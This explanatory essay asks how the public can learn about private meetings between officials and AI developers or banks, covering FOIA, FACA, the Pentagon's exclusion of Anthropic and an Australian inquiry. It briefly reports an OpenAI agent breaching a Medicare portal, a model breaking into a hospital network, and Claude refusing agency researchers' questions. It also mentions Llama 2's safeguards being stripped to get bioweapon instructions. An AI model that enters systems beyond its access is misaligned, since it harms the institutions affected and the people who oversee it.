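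These are good reasons to hold the meeting in private, but they rarely justify keeping the list of attendees secret afterwards. Officials might reasonably wait a few days to release it if banks attended, because depositors may panic when they hear that the Fed has summoned their bank. Japan's finance minister nevertheless confirmed her meeting with the banks two days in advance.

### Can the public learn who met and what officials asked?

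American officials mostly decide what to reveal. The White House named everyone at the May 2023 meeting, while Bessent and Powell announced nothing about their April meeting with banks. Journalists can still uncover such meetings, as Bloomberg did within two days, but their sources disclose only what they want to. Journalists did not report whether the banks at the April meeting had asked for anything in return.

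The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. A journalist could ask the Treasury for Bessent's diary, the invitations, the guest list and any briefing paper from 7 April. The Treasury is supposed to decide within 20 working days, but difficult requests can take years. It may withhold classified material, trade secrets, confidential business information, internal deliberations and many records about bank supervision. Officials would find it much harder to justify withholding the diary and the guest list, because they must release any part of a record that no exemption covers.

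The Supreme Court made the exemption for business information easier to use in 2019. Companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. The exemption usually applies if they keep the information private and gave it to the government on a promise of secrecy. A developer's test results would often qualify.

The act does not cover the president's closest advisers or the vice president's office. Their records go to the National Archives, and the public can't request them until five years after the president leaves office. Records of Harris's May 2023 meeting can't be requested until January 2030, and some could stay closed until 2037. Powell's part in the April meeting is easier to trace because the Fed publishes its chair's diary after a delay, but the diary entries don't show what anyone asked for at a meeting.

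British departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations every three months. Each entry gives the date, the organisation and the purpose, so a reader can learn that a minister met a developer even if neither side announced it. However, the lists appear months later, and the purpose may be only a few words, such as "to discuss AI". They cover government departments but not the Bank of England, so the bank meeting of 22 April would appear only if a minister or senior civil servant attended. American agencies could publish similar lists with little extra work, because their staff already keep diaries.

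Congress exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could not use the act to obtain congressional records of the AI forums that Senator Schumer opened on 13 September 2023. More than 60 senators came to the first forum, which was closed to the press and the public, to hear Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other guests. Senators had to submit their questions in writing. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors, and Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend.

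Schumer replied that senators needed to learn about AI quickly and that guests would debate more honestly without cameras. His office published the guest lists and many of the guests' written statements. After the first forum, he told reporters that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. The show of hands revealed very little, since the guests wanted different rules.

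The most informative exchange leaked. Tristan Harris, who runs a non-profit critical of technology companies, said his team had stripped the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 and got instructions from it for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could find such information online. Senators could have heard this argument in public with only the instructions withheld. Schumer would have had a stronger case if he had closed only the parts that needed secrecy.

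### Do companies shape the rules that bind them?

Large AI companies helped draft the June 2026 order but did not get everything they wanted. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days of early access, and Trump settled on 30. Defenders of their involvement can fairly argue that officials who have never trained a frontier model need help from people with that experience.

Governments can defend their consultations with companies more easily when outsiders can see what the companies asked for. In June 2022 OpenAI told European Commission officials that it was worried about the AI Act treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. It then sent them a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. The draft that the European Parliament approved a year later did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk. TIME obtained the meeting record and the paper through a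 freedom of information request. These documents do not prove that OpenAI caused the change, since other companies had lobbied for it too, but they let readers compare the request with the result, which outsiders cannot do for the American framework.

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 partly to control private influence. A Senate committee worried that advisers working without public scrutiny could push officials towards decisions against the public interest, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) recount in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The act generally applies when officials set up or control a group to get its advice and at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Officials must then file a charter, choose members with a fair balance of views and open the meetings to the public unless they have a legal reason to close them.

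Federal advisory committees must keep detailed minutes of their meetings, even closed ones. Under the current rule, which dates from December 2025, the minutes must list everyone present and describe each matter discussed (eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025)).

A single briefing usually falls outside the act. The rule excludes groups that meet officials to exchange facts, people who give advice individually, and meetings where an agency gives companies its views. Based on what is publicly known, the April bank meeting easily fits these exclusions. The rule also excludes the Federal Reserve's committees. The Supreme Court had already read the act narrowly in 1989, holding that the Justice Department could consult an American Bar Association committee about possible judges without following the act. The Court said Congress had not meant to cover "every formal and informal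 consultation" with a group.

The act is more likely to cover a standing group. The federal appeals court in Washington considers whether a group has fixed members, an organised structure and a specific purpose, and whether its members give advice as a group. The court set out this test in a case about President Clinton's health care task force, which met in private at least 20 times in April and May 1993 (D.C. Circuit, 1993). The act did not apply to the task force because the court counted Hillary Clinton, its only member without a government job, as an official.

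Companies can also influence a group without joining it. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a group of officials who wrote an energy policy after meeting many energy companies. Two organisations sued, arguing that lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The appeals court disagreed in 2005, ruling that only people with a vote or a veto over the group's decisions counted as members. A lobbyist can therefore attend every meeting and propose text without becoming a member, as long as officials make the decisions. The Washington Post obtained a list of the group's meetings in 2007, too late to affect the policy.

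The Super Intelligence Force consists of officials, so it can probably consult developers in the same way. Its meeting with the Accord's six signatories on 3 December was probably outside the act too, because the companies were setting deadlines for themselves. The act might apply if the task force met the same six companies every month and asked them to recommend jointly how Congress should define "super intelligence". That group would have fixed members and a purpose, and it would give the government collective advice.

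Even then, Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, might be able to avoid the act's requirements. He is also the Director of National Intelligence, and the rule lets the director exempt a committee that his own office sets up or uses if he decides that it can't follow the act for reasons of national security. If he used the exemption, he could limit the damage to public trust by publishing the members' names and a summary of their advice.

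In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council for talks with companies that run power grids, banks and other essential services. It exempted the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act so that companies could give joint advice in private. The department abolished the council in March 2025 and by early 2026 was preparing a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience. Without such a body, officials have to rely on the act's general exclusions, and cautious company lawyers may tell their clients to say less. A new council would help with urgent warnings, but it should not become a place where developers privately write the rules for testing their own models.

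### Do officials treat companies alike?

On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon decided to bar Anthropic's products from its supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon had never before labelled an American company a supply chain risk. While the two sides fought in court, the White House worked with Anthropic on the June order and on the company's latest model releases, CNN reported. Trump said in June that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. That same month his Commerce Secretary imposed the licence requirement that took two of the company's models offline.

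The administration's defenders can say that the Pentagon needs software that will not refuse an order during an operation, while the White House needs advice from people who understand frontier models. According to Steptoe, the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The D.C. Circuit judges who upheld the exclusion found the Pentagon's concern about lives reasonable.

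The Pentagon's label for Anthropic, "supply chain risk", suggests something worse than a disagreement over terms. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. By the time of the D.C. ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The White House had no reason to stop consulting Anthropic if the Pentagon feared only that Claude might refuse a task, but if the Pentagon feared sabotage, the White House was taking advice on national security from a company the Pentagon considered a security threat.

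The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law requires before an exclusion. Mondaq reported that the D.C. Circuit treated this as a harmless error, which may worry other developers.

Trump had a private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on 27 September, two days before the lunch at which six companies signed the Accord. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported the dinner, but officials released no details. A competitor could reasonably wonder whether the two men had discussed the Accord's text.

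No evidence has emerged that they did, and Anthropic may only have been catching up with its rivals' access to Trump. The dinner was to be the first private meeting between Trump and Amodei, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to meet Trump with AI safety concern rising* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Three days earlier, Altman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had attended a White House state dinner that Amodei missed. Huang also advises Trump on AI, according to an AFP report on NDTV. Before the lunch, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the visiting executives were more likely to be "fêted than reprimanded". Such treatment is a problem for the public even if every company receives it.

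Officials can't give every company equal time, and they shouldn't, because a developer whose model has just broken into a hospital's network needs more attention than one with nothing to report. But officials can publish the date and subject of each private meeting with a company that is negotiating an agreement, and offer the other companies a call on the same subject. They can also apply the same written criteria to each model, though the secrecy of the August framework makes it impossible to check whether they do.

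### Who answers if the warning was wrong or a company failed?

An official who warns companies about a danger that never appears will rarely face legal consequences. A bank that spent millions on needless repairs generally could not sue the government, because federal law excludes claims over officials' policy choices and over false information. This makes sense because officials who feared lawsuits might warn too late, but somebody should still find out whether the warning was sound.

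The American government did this after a false alarm in 1976. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. On 24 March President Ford met leading scientists at the White House and announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

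Joseph Califano, health secretary under Ford's successor, asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to study what had gone wrong. They concluded, among other things, that officials had not prepared to reconsider their decision as evidence came in. Bessent and Powell could have avoided that mistake by setting a date, perhaps three months after the April meeting, to compare what they had told the banks about Mythos with what it had done since.

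Legislators can ask for such a comparison too. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that members of both parties raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. The committee could usefully ask him which serious flaws the banks repaired because of the April meeting. He might have to answer in private, but the committee could publish the number of flaws repaired.

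When a company breaks a voluntary promise, officials often cannot penalize it, as with the Accord. They can still make an executive explain the failure in public. Australian legislators did so on 6 October 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began by apologising to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. OpenAI had learned of the June breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Asked why the company had not contacted ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, which he admitted was "not good enough".

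KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the hearing was public and that the 12 committee members came from several parties. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood a breach, and that it supported a framework for mandatory disclosure. Australians can hold the company to both statements because he made them on the record. Anthropic's head of safeguards also testified, saying his company would have reported such a breach within days.

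OpenAI still controlled some of what the public saw. Altman declined to appear, and Kwon took no questions from journalists before he testified. The hearing focused on the company, although the government had also been slow.

On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and that the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The messages also showed government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. An apology from Kwon could not have revealed any of this. Legislators need to question the company and read the officials' messages, because each side has a reason to talk mainly about the other's delay.

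A public hearing would have been a bad way to deliver the original warning. In mid-September the agency was still confirming the flaw and strengthening its systems, and a televised discussion could have helped other attackers. By October the agency had had about three weeks to make repairs. Other governments could follow the same order, with a private warning first and a public hearing once the danger has passed.

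### A list for judging any meeting

A citizen, journalist or legislator can judge a private meeting by asking seven questions:

1. **Who attended?** Officials should publish the names and employers of everyone there, within days if possible.
2. **What evidence did officials rely on?** They should say how much came from the developer and who else had checked it.
3. **What did officials ask for?** Each request needs a deadline, even if officials have to keep a technical detail secret.
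4. **What did the companies ask for or receive?** This includes contracts, legal protection, early access to a model and changes to a draft rule.
5. **What about those left out?** Officials should explain how they will warn or consult smaller firms and the public.
6. **Who will check the result?** The checker needs access to the companies' records and must not depend on their goodwill.
7. **When will officials review the meeting?** A named official should report by a fixed date on what changed and whether the warning was right.

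The table applies the list to the bank meeting of April 2026 and the White House meeting of May 2023.

| Question | Banks, 7 April 2026 | Developers, 4 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who attended? | No official list; unnamed sources identified five bankers | All ten officials and four executives, named the same day |
| What evidence? | Mostly Anthropic's claims, some of which outsiders could check; officials did not publish their own assessment | None published; the meeting was about AI risks in general |
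| What did officials ask for? | Reportedly, to take Mythos seriously and use it to find flaws; no reported deadline | More openness, testing and security, and use of two voluntary documents; no deadline |
| What did companies ask for or receive? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What about those left out? | No reported plan to warn smaller banks | A public readout, but no outside experts on the list of those present |
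| Who will check? | Nobody named, though the Fed's examiners could | Nobody named, though anyone could watch the public test of models in August |
| When will officials review it? | No reported date | No date in the readout |

The May 2023 meeting does better on openness, mainly because the White House published a readout. This was easy to do, since the officials had no secret flaw to protect and the companies welcomed the publicity. The April meeting was harder to hold in the open, so it should be judged somewhat more leniently on the third question. There is less reason for leniency on the first and fifth, because publishing a guest list or sending a letter to small banks would not have helped attackers.

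The April meeting could still prove more useful than the 2023 White House meeting, because the Fed has examiners who can check what the banks repaired, while the White House had no comparable way to inspect developers. Bessent and the Fed could fill most of the gaps in the April column now by publishing the guest list, what they asked the banks to do, and how many serious flaws the banks have repaired since.
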